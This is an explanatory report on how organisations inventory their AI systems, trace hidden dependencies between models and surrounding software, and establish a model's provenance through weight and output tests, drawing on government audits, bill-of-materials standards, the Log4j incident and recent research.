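In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they were using or had tried in the past five years. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems in total (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), shows that 120 were in use, 167 were continuing experiments and 141 had ended. The organisations did not know the status of the other five.

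Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 percent, were in the government's public register of algorithms. This overstates the register's gaps, because not every system had to be in it and about a third of the 433 had already ended.

The organisations reported risk assessments for 132 of the 287 AI systems in use or on trial. They had made none for 81 and did not know whether one existed for the other 74, so 54 percent of the systems had no known assessment. Some organisations were waiting for a trial to end before assessing the system, but a third of the systems that the organisations themselves classed as high-risk had no assessment. The organisations also did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected.

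The organisations classed 155 systems as minimal risk and only 30 as high risk. The court pointed out that they had a reason to choose the lower class, because the EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems and almost none on minimal-risk ones. In a presentation of the results, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that expected to reclassify some of its systems once it looked at them properly.

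The court did not check the answers for accuracy or completeness, so 433 is the number of systems that the organisations knew about and chose to report. They had bought 83 of the 287 active systems from suppliers. One organisation told the auditors that ordinary software increasingly contains AI and that it could easily acquire some without knowing. Any system acquired this way would be missing from the count.

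The register had grown to 675 algorithms by January 2025, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. Ministries promised parliament they would register their high-risk AI by the end of that year. In August the cabinet conceded that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

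### Britain's transparency records

The UK publishes a separate record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments were slow to start. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" (quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*). By May 2025 there were 59 records, and departments had added 53 of them in the 12 months after publication became compulsory, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

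The government then promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by that March. It kept the promise, and the total reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. But the promise did not cover tools that departments had not identified, or the public bodies attached to departments.

Nobody can calculate from these records what share of tools is missing, because the total is unknown. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the technology department kept a register of AI across government. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the transparency records in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). These cover tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public, so they could omit a model that predicts when a ministry's boilers will fail. The government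 evaluated the records in March 2026, but Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a study of whether they improve public understanding and trust, not whether they are complete.

### What a bill of materials contains

Companies use bills of materials to find vulnerable code in ordinary software. *AIGen* (2026) points out that these lists often leave out datasets and training settings. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have therefore added fields for AI.

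The CycloneDX guide includes a sample entry for a fictional text-to-speech model. The entry gives the model's name, publisher and version. A field called "ancestors" names the older model the developers started from, base-phoneme-model version 0.9.0. Another field points to a separate entry for the training recordings. The entry also gives the model's error rate, 3.2 percent of words, and its known limitations, such as poor results in languages other than English.

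The ancestors field is the most useful one when a model turns out to be faulty. If base-phoneme-model had a defect, an organisation could search all its bills of materials for that name and find every model whose entry lists it as an ancestor. The entry for the recordings gives their version only as "SNAPSHOT", so an investigator could not tell from it which recordings the developers had used.

SPDX gained a set of fields for models and another for datasets in April 2024. The dataset fields cover where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive information. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 volunteers considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. They made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, choosing information that real projects were likely to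 have. They wanted people to adopt the format, and a longer list would probably have put many off. A document can therefore meet the standard and still leave out most of what an investigator needs.

### How complete the documents are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much is missing from AI inventories. They ran a free tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The tool builds a CycloneDX file from each model's public page and scores the file out of 100. It calculates the share of fields present in each of five categories, weights the categories and deducts points if important fields are missing.

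The average score was 54 and the best was 68.7. Every file had the compulsory fields, worth 20 points, but these hold details such as the format's name and a serial number. The files listed a licence for 73 percent of models, training datasets for 39 percent, technical limitations for 17 percent and a safety assessment for 10 percent. Almost every file would have passed a check that the description field was filled in, but only 211 descriptions (0.22 percent) contained more than placeholder text.

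Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 files, and it is hard to believe that no developer had described what a model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their results cover only public models, and a vendor's private documents could be better or worse. The field-by-field results do not include ancestors, so they do not show how often a search for a faulty parent model would succeed.

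Rajbahadur and colleagues had more encouraging results when they interviewed ten practitioners and tried the SPDX format at a multinational company. The format covered the company's legal and ethical checklists and let the company automate some of its paperwork for AI from other suppliers. But they were testing whether the format had room for the right information, and judging by the Hugging Face figures, developers often don't supply it.

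The Y2K guide asked for some things that neither kind of AI record contains:

| What the Y2K guide asked for | First federal AI inventories | Bill of materials for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Business process supported | Yes, in the summary | Only the uses its maker had in mind |
| Owner | Yes, a contact | The publisher, not the department that uses the model |
| Technical make-up | No | Yes, including datasets and ancestors |
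| Connections to other systems | No | Only the formats of inputs and outputs |
| Whether anyone can repair it | No | Only indirectly, through the licence and training details |

An organisation could fill most of these gaps by using the same name for each model in both records. It would still have to record the connections separately, and the Air Force found its worst Y2K faults in connections like these.

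### Estimating what a search missed

An organisation can estimate how many models it has failed to find by searching twice, in different ways, and checking how many models turn up in both searches. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

In an invented example, an insurer asks its managers which models they use, and this survey finds 120. Its engineers separately search the company's server and network logs and find 100. When they compare the lists, 60 models appear on both. The survey therefore found 60 percent of the models in the logs. If it also found 60 percent of all the insurer's models, the total is:

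120 × 100 / 60 = 200

Together the searches found 160 different models (120 + 100 − 60), so about 40 of an estimated 200 remain unfound. The true total could be between roughly 180 and 220 due to chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the survey was as likely to find a model that appears in the logs as one that doesn't. This is often untrue. A busy model has many log entries and a manager who remembers it, so both searches tend to find it, while both miss a forgotten model. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the insurer also has 50 old score tables like the invented bank's, which no manager remembers and which don't appear in the logs. The three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 200, although the true total is 250.

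The estimate can also be too high. If managers mostly remember products they have bought, while the logs mostly show models that the insurer's own staff built, the two lists will overlap too little. With an overlap of 30, the formula gives 400. Poor record-keeping has the same effect. If 20 of the 60 shared models have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 300.

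Once the insurer has matched the names carefully, it should treat 200 as a minimum, because it is looking for forgotten models. A third search that depends on neither memory nor logs could help, such as reading purchase contracts or having an AI agent go through old code.

### Can software keep the list up to date?

Critics often object that inventories are paperwork and go out of date almost at once, and the IRS's experience supports this. By June 2025 the agency had not yet asked its units to update their entries for that year, although one research group had already lost 63 employees who worked on AI. GAO suspected that more projects had stopped than the inventory showed.

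Supporters of automated discovery say that software can do much of the listing. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes tools that identify a program's components by examining the finished program, its installation files or its source code. *AIGen* builds bills of materials from the records that software keeps during model training, and uses a language model to extract further details from unstructured documents. Another program could search network logs every night for calls to AI providers.

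Scanning works well for models that an organisation holds itself, because it has the files and often the training records. A nightly scan could detect a new model within a day, whereas the IRS took more than two and a half years to list its insider-threat tool. Someone would still have to record what the model was for and who was responsible for it, since a file of weights contains neither. For a model served by a provider, a scan can find the model name that a program calls but not the weights.

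Automated discovery is much less effective for models embedded in vendors' products, because the buyer usually has neither the source code nor the training records. If the product runs on the buyer's own computers, a scan might find a large file of weights or a library for running neural networks. Either would suggest that the product contains a model, but probably wouldn't show who trained it or on what data. A scanner couldn't read anything in the invented railway's sealed cameras. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the buyer's logs show only ordinary traffic to the vendor.

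Buyers tend to record the product instead of the model. The US International Trade Commission's *AI Inventory* (2026) lists M365 Copilot as the product used to sort incoming email, with between 1 and 100 users. If a particular language model turned out to be faulty, the commission could not tell from this entry whether it was affected and would have to ask Microsoft.

A buyer can demand a bill of materials before signing a contract, when the vendor has the most reason to agree. It can also ask its own staff what they use. In 2021 GAO found that most federal agencies whose officers used facial recognition did not track systems owned by others, such as states or companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start, and ten had done so by November 2023.

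## Hidden dependencies between a model and the software around it

Even with a complete list of its models, an organisation would not know which other programs depend on each one. Software engineers usually treat these unrecorded dependencies as technical debt, a metaphor that explains some of the dependencies' behaviour better than the rest.

### Where the debt metaphor fits

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on software for managing short-term investments. He wrote that releasing a first version of a program "is like going into debt". A little debt gets the product to customers sooner, and the programmers repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the interest is the extra time they spend working around code that isn't quite right.

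The debt metaphor explains why a sensible team might take a shortcut and even leave it in place. Fowler (2009) argues in *Technical Debt Quadrant* that the interest may be too small to justify a repair if the shortcut is in a part of the program that people rarely touch. He adds that good teams also take on debt without knowing it, because they often need a year of work on a program to learn how they should have designed it. He could not think of a financial equivalent for this prudent but unintentional debt.

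Technical debt also differs from a loan in that nobody can measure it reliably and it doesn't always grow. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (Li, Soliman and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 42 to 44 percent of known shortcuts became more expensive to repair over time and 8 to 14 percent became cheaper.

When applied to buried AI components, the debt metaphor misleads most by implying that the borrower pays the interest. If no programmer has edited the invented bank's table of loan points since 1987, the table has made almost no work for the programmers, and the harm has fallen on rejected applicants instead. Fowler's advice about rarely touched code is sound for a team deciding how to spend its own time, but it is a poor guide to which old models an auditor should leave alone.

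### How models tie programs together

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, applied the debt metaphor to models. It argued that models are quick to build but expensive to maintain, largely because of their connections to other software and data. In a mature system, the learning code might be 5 percent of the total or less, while the rest moves data in and out. A hypothetical electricity company that uses a model to predict which of its transformers will fail can illustrate the main mechanisms the paper describes.

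Entanglement means that a model's inputs affect one another's weights, which Sculley and colleagues summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the electricity company adds oil temperature to its model and retrains it, the weight for a transformer's age will probably change. When two inputs carry some of the same information, training divides the weight between them, so adding or removing one changes the other's weight. Engineers therefore cannot test the new input on its own.

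A correction cascade begins when a model almost solves a new problem, and engineers train a second model to adjust its output. The electricity company's coastal transformers corrode in salt air, so its engineers train a small model to correct the main model's scores for those transformers. If someone later fixes the main model's errors, the small model still compensates for them, and the coastal predictions get worse.

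An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing. For instance, a company's purchasing program might read the model's scores from a log file to decide how many spare transformers to order. Sculley and colleagues say that engineers working to a deadline will naturally use the most convenient data available unless something stops them.

Models can also depend on unstable data, which another team or company may change at any time. The transformer model might use a storm index from a weather service that revises its formula every spring. Even a correction to the index can make the model's output worse, because the model was fitted to the old errors. The company could use a frozen copy of the index, but it would gradually go out of date.

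Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data used to train its successor. If the company inspects only transformers with high scores, most of the faults it records will be in those transformers. Two separate systems can also influence each other through the outside world, which is harder to notice. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose trading models react to each other's bids.

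Programmers often test a new method by adding a branch to the live program and never remove the branch, which leaves an abandoned code path. In the electricity company, someone might reuse an old setting and unknowingly switch on a model that the engineers rejected years ago. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

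Sculley and colleagues described their own experience and did not count how often each problem occurred. Their account is good evidence that these dependencies exist in large systems, but it cannot be used to estimate how many a particular organisation has.

### When a more accurate model causes a fault

Suppose the invented electricity company has 10,000 transformers. Its model gives each one a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the transformer will fail within a year. A second program, maintained by another team, orders an inspection for every transformer that scores above 0.5. A third program counts these orders, and planners use the count to measure the network's condition.

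The scores have always been too high. The 1,000 transformers (10 percent of the network) that score above 0.5 have an average score of 0.7, which implies 700 failures, but only 360 would fail without an inspection. An engineer recalibrates the model so that its scores match the real failure rates. The transformers stay in the same order of risk, but the average for these 1,000 falls to 0.36, and only 400 of them (4 percent of the network) still score above 0.5.

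| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers the second program flags | 1,000 | 400 |
| Flagged transformers that would fail without an inspection | 360 | 240 |
| Failures among the original 1,000 that inspectors no longer prevent | 0 | 120 |

The model's probabilities are now more accurate, yet inspectors prevent a third fewer failures, because nobody has changed the threshold of 0.5.

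That threshold used to be a good choice. If an inspection costs £500 and prevents a failure that would cost £5,000, it is worth inspecting any transformer whose probability of failure p satisfies:

p × 5,000 > 500, or p > 0.1

The old scale overstated risk, so a transformer with a real risk of 0.1 scored about 0.5. Whoever set the threshold at 0.5 had compensated for this, perhaps by trial and error and without realising it. The correct threshold on the new scale is 0.1, which would select the same 1,000 transformers as before.

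Meanwhile, inspection orders have fallen by 60 percent. The planners conclude that the network is in much better condition and cut the replacement budget, although no transformer has changed. All three programs are working as intended, and each would pass its own tests.

Sculley and colleagues warn about fixed thresholds of this kind and suggest setting them automatically from recent data. They also recommend checking whether a model's predictions match what happens, but here that check would have shown only that the model had improved. They suggest an alarm on the number of actions a system takes, which would have worked if the company had set a minimum as well as a maximum. They also consider it a warning sign when programs exchange predictions as plain numbers. If each score had included the model's version, the second program could have rejected scores from a version it did not recognise.

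Even with an alarm, someone would have to find out why the count had dropped. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring models using information about the systems around them, describes a website where visits by younger users suddenly fall. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed, and each calls for a different response. Engineers need to know about the surrounding system to tell these apart, but organisations often keep that knowledge in chat threads and personal notes. A new employee at the electricity company would probably not learn from the official documentation why the threshold was 0.5.

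### Counting the debt that programmers admit

Nobody can measure technical debt directly, so researchers count the cases programmers admit to, usually in comments such as "TODO: fix this properly". *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) cites an earlier study that collected 68,820 such comments from 2,641 machine-learning projects. The study sorted them into 23 types, and data dependencies were the most common, which fits what Sculley and colleagues had reported from Google.

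*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) examined software that uses language models, using 93,142 Python files from 37,944 GitHub projects in a January 2024 collection. After removing duplicates and other irrelevant text, the researchers had 340,840 code comments and identified 6,042 (1.8 percent) as admissions of debt. They classified a sample of 998 by hand. The largest category specific to language models, with 66 comments, concerned prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model. The five categories specific to language models accounted for only 181 of the 998 comments, so most of the admitted debt was apparently of kinds that any software might have.

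*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 others. A detector classed 3.95 percent of comments in the language-model projects as admitting technical debt, compared with 4.10 percent in the machine-learning projects and 3.23 percent in the rest. These differences are small, and in a manual check of 377 comments flagged in language-model projects, 44 percent were false positives. If the detector's error rate differs between the groups, the ranking could easily change.

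They also found a new category, which they call model dependency debt. Its comments are mostly about waiting for someone else to update a software library, although the name suggests code that relies on a particular model. The category contained 16 of the 143 comments they could classify, or 11 percent.

Their figures on how long debt lasts are more useful to an auditor. Programmers in the language-model projects removed about half of the admissions the detector found, but only 4.2 percent of the first ones in each file. The figure was also 4.2 percent in ordinary software and 2.8 percent in older machine-learning software, so early shortcuts seem to last whether or not AI is involved. Some of the language-model projects were only a few years old, so their programmers may still fix the shortcuts. But removing a comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. Li and colleagues cite a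 study in which 20 to 50 percent of such comments disappeared by accident.

AI coding tools are another way for poorly understood code to enter a system. For *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 code comments that mentioned AI tools and found 81 that also admitted technical debt. In 17 of these, the programmer had put off testing. One had accepted a function from the coding assistant Copilot and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). The study cannot show how common this is, because it misses AI-written code that programmers paste in without a comment.

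*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that developers never acknowledge most of the technical debt in prompts. It describes prompts with no owner, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and wording that works only with a particular version of a model. The claim is plausible because a prompt is written in ordinary language and so seems to need no explanation, though counting comments could not prove it.

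Agents, which choose their own tools and carry out tasks in several steps, make dependencies even harder to record. According to *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), their dependencies keep changing while they run. A list made at installation could be wrong a day later. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* reported in June 2026 that no study had yet examined the technical debt that programmers admit to in such systems.

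### What these studies cannot see

Nearly all this research uses public code, most of it in Python. Banks and tax agencies keep their programs private, and many are in COBOL.

Li and colleagues studied admitted debt inside a private company, a large maker of embedded systems that they kept anonymous at its request. They searched its records with trained classifiers, then interviewed 12 of its staff. The classifiers found admissions in 16.3 percent of the entries in the company's list of tasks and bugs, 12.7 percent of the notes programmers attached to their changes, and only 2.6 percent of code comments. The classifiers made a fair number of mistakes, and the task list covered more projects than the code did, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a study of comments alone would miss much of the debt a company's staff have written down.

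Staff may also prefer not to record debt. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 101 developers, which found that fear of being made responsible for debt discouraged those in industry from admitting it. Staff also can't record dependencies they don't know about. The engineers who maintain the invented transformer model could document every shortcut honestly and still leave out the purchasing program that reads their log file.

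### Log4j: a component several layers down

The search for Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, shows how much work a deeply buried component can cause. In July 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a new feature for retrieving data that contained a serious flaw. An attacker who could get a specially written message into a program's log could make Log4j fetch and run the attacker's code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December, a day before the official fix.

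By then, developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and many operators did not know they had it. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that the vulnerability affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8 percent of the largest public collection.

The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, drew on nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that nobody had a list of Log4j's users, and that copies embedded in other components were hard to find with common scanning methods. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of work for one person. That figure includes repairs, so the time spent finding the copies is unknown. The board also spoke to groups whose members used bills of materials, and none reported having found vulnerable copies that way.

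The board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". It made this forecast seven months after the disclosure, when many organisations had still not finished their repairs, so the forecast was reasonable. The damage had been smaller than experts predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but many organisations did not collect the information that would have revealed one. The board also could not reach every sector in its 90-day review, and it named medical devices and home networking equipment as possible gaps. Old copies could be especially hard to find in such products.

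In one respect, Log4j was easier to trace than a model's output, because the flawed code was in a file with a known name, JndiLookup.class, which operators could search for and delete. A risk score that passes from one program to another is just a number, and may have a different name in each. But Log4j's users had to act quickly because attackers were making about 400 attempts a second within five days, by the internet company Cloudflare's count. An organisation tracing a faulty score will often have time to search more than once.

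### Tracing dependencies after the fact

Before the electricity company changes its model again, it needs to find everything that uses the scores. Its engineers could begin by searching all the company's code for the name of the file or database column that contains them. This takes little work, but it misses programs that use the scores under another name, as well as spreadsheets and vendors' products. Sculley and colleagues note that standard programming tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but tools that trace dependencies on data are much less common. They describe one that lets engineers label each data source and then automatically checks what depends on it. It works only if people have added the labels, which is unlikely in a system from the 1980s.

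When Israel's national cyber agency responded to Log4j, it ran scanners inside and at the edge of networks and compared the results with a database of system configurations and with data from internet providers. The agency attributed its quick repairs mainly to having the right people and resources in place, so the case doesn't show how much combining these methods helped.

Access logs record which programs read the scores, including programs whose source code the company doesn't have. Their main weakness is that they can miss programs that rarely run. A 90-day log has only about a one-in-four chance of including a job that runs once a year (90 / 365 ≈ 0.25), so the company should keep records for at least 13 months. Logs also miss indirect users. The program that counts inspection orders never reads the scores, so the engineers would find it only by repeating the search for programs that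 read the orders. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access from the start so that every new user must ask permission, but they give no figures on how many hidden users this reveals.

Engineers can also switch the output off for a short time and see who complains, which they sometimes call a "scream test". This can reveal users they did not find in the code or logs, but it can also do harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations which took systems out of service because of Log4j disrupted their own work. The test can also miss programs that fail without raising an error. For example, if the inspection program treats a missing score as zero, it will order no inspections. The company should try the switch-off on a copy of the system first, and be ready to restore the live scores within minutes.

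A less risky test would be to mark the scores. The company could make every score end in the same three digits, so that 0.412 becomes 0.412777, and then search its other databases for numbers with that ending. The change is too small to affect most decisions. But a program that rounds the scores, or stores only whether a transformer passed the threshold, would erase the mark.

To find out which inputs the model relies on, Sculley and colleagues recommend leaving out one input at a time and measuring the effect on the model's performance. If performance doesn't change, the engineers can remove that input. The test doesn't show who uses the model's output.

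An AI agent can read all the code and follow a score from program to program even when its name changes, which a simple text search cannot do. Agents can already migrate parts of old business software, but finding every hidden dependency is a different task. The company could test an agent by planting 20 known dependencies in a copy of its software. If the agent finds 18, it probably finds about 90 percent of similar dependencies, although real ones may be better hidden.

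An agent cannot find a dependency that does not appear in the material it reads. The planners who cut the replacement budget saw the count of inspection orders in a monthly report and made the decision themselves. Someone would have to ask the people who receive the report what they use it for to find that dependency.

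## Establishing where a model came from

Suppose ten years pass at the invented housing association. The model letters-3 still sorts tenants' letters, but nobody can find its bill of materials, and researchers have just reported that the public model Base-A underrates urgent messages written in poor English. The association first needs to know which model its server is running, since someone may have replaced the file. It also needs to know whether that model descends from Base-A, and what data went into it. Finally, it needs to know whether the descent matters, because further training may have removed the fault. Each question takes different evidence. Proof that letters-3 came from Base-A is a reason to test it on urgent letters in poor English, but it doesn't show that any tenant waited too long for a repair.

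### Why documents from the release are not enough

The simplest record of a model's identity is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Identical files have the same hash, so an auditor can compare hashes to confirm that a file is an unaltered copy of a published model. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nearly everyone who adapts a model changes its weights. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), compress it or merge it with another model, then often rename it.

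Written descriptions of a model's origin depend on the person who publishes the altered model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that on Hugging Face the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it, and that more than 60 percent of models document no parentage. A developer can also hide a watermark in a model, but only before releasing it. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which no watermarking scheme reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the weights). Detailed training logs would be better evidence, if the developer kept them and still exists.

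Even an accurate and complete document covers only what was known at release. It can't list a fault that researchers discover six years later, or a later court ruling against one of the datasets. Investigators therefore need tests that work on the model itself.

### Comparing weights

If an investigator has the weights of both models, the most reliable evidence comes from the random numbers with which training begins. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. (A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to disprove.)

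One way to test whether a model was fine-tuned from another is to compare the order of the units in their layers. Each layer of a network contains thousands of these small calculating units, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged, so their order is arbitrary. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 512 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 512 in its parent. In an unrelated model, the closest match to unit 512 could be anywhere in the layer.

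The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing that makes the weights as similar as possible overall. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and π(i) is the position of the unit paired with unit i. If every unit is paired with the unit at the same position in the other model, r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. The test converts r into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

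These p-values are exact under assumptions that standard training methods satisfy. An investigator who sets the threshold at 1 percent will wrongly link 1 percent of independent pairs, even if both models learned from the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) than its parent. The method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

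Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. It gives no exact guarantee, but it separated the same related and unrelated pairs, and it can show which layers of a smaller model came from a larger one.

Both tests classify a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it was then trained to imitate another model's answers, a process called distillation. A model that tests as independent may therefore still have learned from a faulty one.

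Newer methods are faster and need less data, but most have the same limitation. Thakur and Khoury remove a pattern that training produces in all models of this type, then compare what is distinctive about each model's weights. In two benchmarks of 52 and 45 pairs, this perfectly separated descendants from independent and distilled models, and deliberate disguises did not change the score. The benchmark models were small, although the method also correctly classified ten public models based on the Llama 2 design. It can't show which of two related models came first, so an investigator still needs release dates or other records. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) adds an intermediate category for models from the same series, which share a design and training process but not a base model. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and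 it can return an inconclusive result.

### Comparing outputs

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model has to compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) rely on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually keeps much of its parent's behaviour. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the candidate parent and control models known not to be ancestors of the suspect, and compare only the first token of each answer.

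For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. The statistic is a z-score, the gap between the two rates of agreement divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce. The test finds a relationship only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control. The required strength of evidence rises with the number of controls, which keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

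In an invented example, a contractor offers the housing association a product called ClearPost and says that it trained the model from scratch. The association's engineer suspects that it is a fine-tuned Base-A. She sends both models 1,000 prompts, and they agree on 620. Unrelated models agree with ClearPost on 50 percent. If that rate is treated as known exactly, then:

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) = 0.12 / 0.0158 ≈ 7.6

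Luck would produce a z-score this high less than once in a trillion tries. If the engineer also measured the 50 percent on 1,000 prompts, that figure has its own sampling error and z falls to about 5.4, which luck would still produce very rarely.

The calculation shows that ClearPost agrees with Base-A more often than with the models the engineer chose as controls, but this does not prove that ClearPost descends from Base-A. Both might have learned from the same collection of housing letters, or from the same older model. The number would also be the same if Base-A descended from ClearPost.

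The result depends on the choice of controls. If the engineer replaced general-purpose chatbots with other models trained on official correspondence, the rate for unrelated models might rise to 61 percent. She might also accidentally include a control that descends from Base-A and agrees with ClearPost just as often.

| Agreement between ClearPost and the control | z with 1,000 prompts | z with 100,000 prompts |
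|---|---|---|
| 50% (general chatbot) | 7.6 | 76 |
| 61% (unrelated model trained on similar letters) | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 62% (undetected descendant of Base-A) | 0 | 0 |

With the 61 percent control and 1,000 prompts, the evidence against the contractor disappears. Sending more prompts doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000, even a one-point difference looks overwhelming, though slightly different training data could easily cause it. The 62 percent control would hide a true relationship however many prompts she sent.

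Nikolić and colleagues found the same pattern in two benchmarks with over 600 models in total. With 3,000 prompts, their test found 80 to 90 percent of the relationships that existed, and 90 to 95 percent of those it reported were real. With more prompts, the test found more relationships but also reported more false ones. When they cut the controls to four chosen at random, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55 percent in one benchmark and below 10 percent in the other, which had more varied models.

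The test also works badly when the two models expect differently formatted prompts, which is common because developers often turn a plain text-completion model into a chatbot. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model does not, since shared mistakes are better evidence than shared knowledge. Across 770 pairs, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, this method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs and the older test detected 19.4 percent. When all the models received prompts in the same plain format, the older test did far better and ranked pairs slightly more accurately overall.

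In a large search, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can produce as many false matches as true ones. If an organisation tests 1,000 models and 10 descend from a faulty parent, the method should flag about 9 of the descendants and about 10 unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for an accusation. Neither test was designed to work against someone who knows the questions and trains the model to answer them differently.

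*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most earlier methods for using rules of thumb without statistical guarantees, and proposes a method that has such guarantees. A developer who has kept a record of its training data can also get exact results from a model's outputs, using the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Many developers don't want to disclose this record, partly because they fear copyright claims, so an outside auditor may have to persuade the developer to run the test or release part of the record.

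### Checking which model a service is running

A customer who calls a model by name over a network may want to know whether the provider is running that model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests the null hypothesis that a service's answers have the same probability distribution as those of a reference copy. For each of 20 to 25 prompts, the customer needs about ten answers each from the service and the reference copy.

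The test counts how many positions in two answers to the same prompt contain the same character. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

For example, if answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average and answers from different sources match at 17, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It should be close to 0 for two identical models. The tester can estimate how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

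In simulations with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 percent). The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect, except when both came from the Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the services failed. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's published weights by as much as a different model would. The test can't show why a service failed. The provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software.

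But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually detected quantised versions of smaller models barely more often than the false-alarm rate. The paper also found that copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, can differ greatly because of the software that runs them. Some of the 11 failures may therefore have been harmless.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for these differences by calibrating their test on many legitimate ways of running the same model. The test kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services they tried. It could also detect a provider that secretly answered one request in ten with another model, using a few hundred requests.

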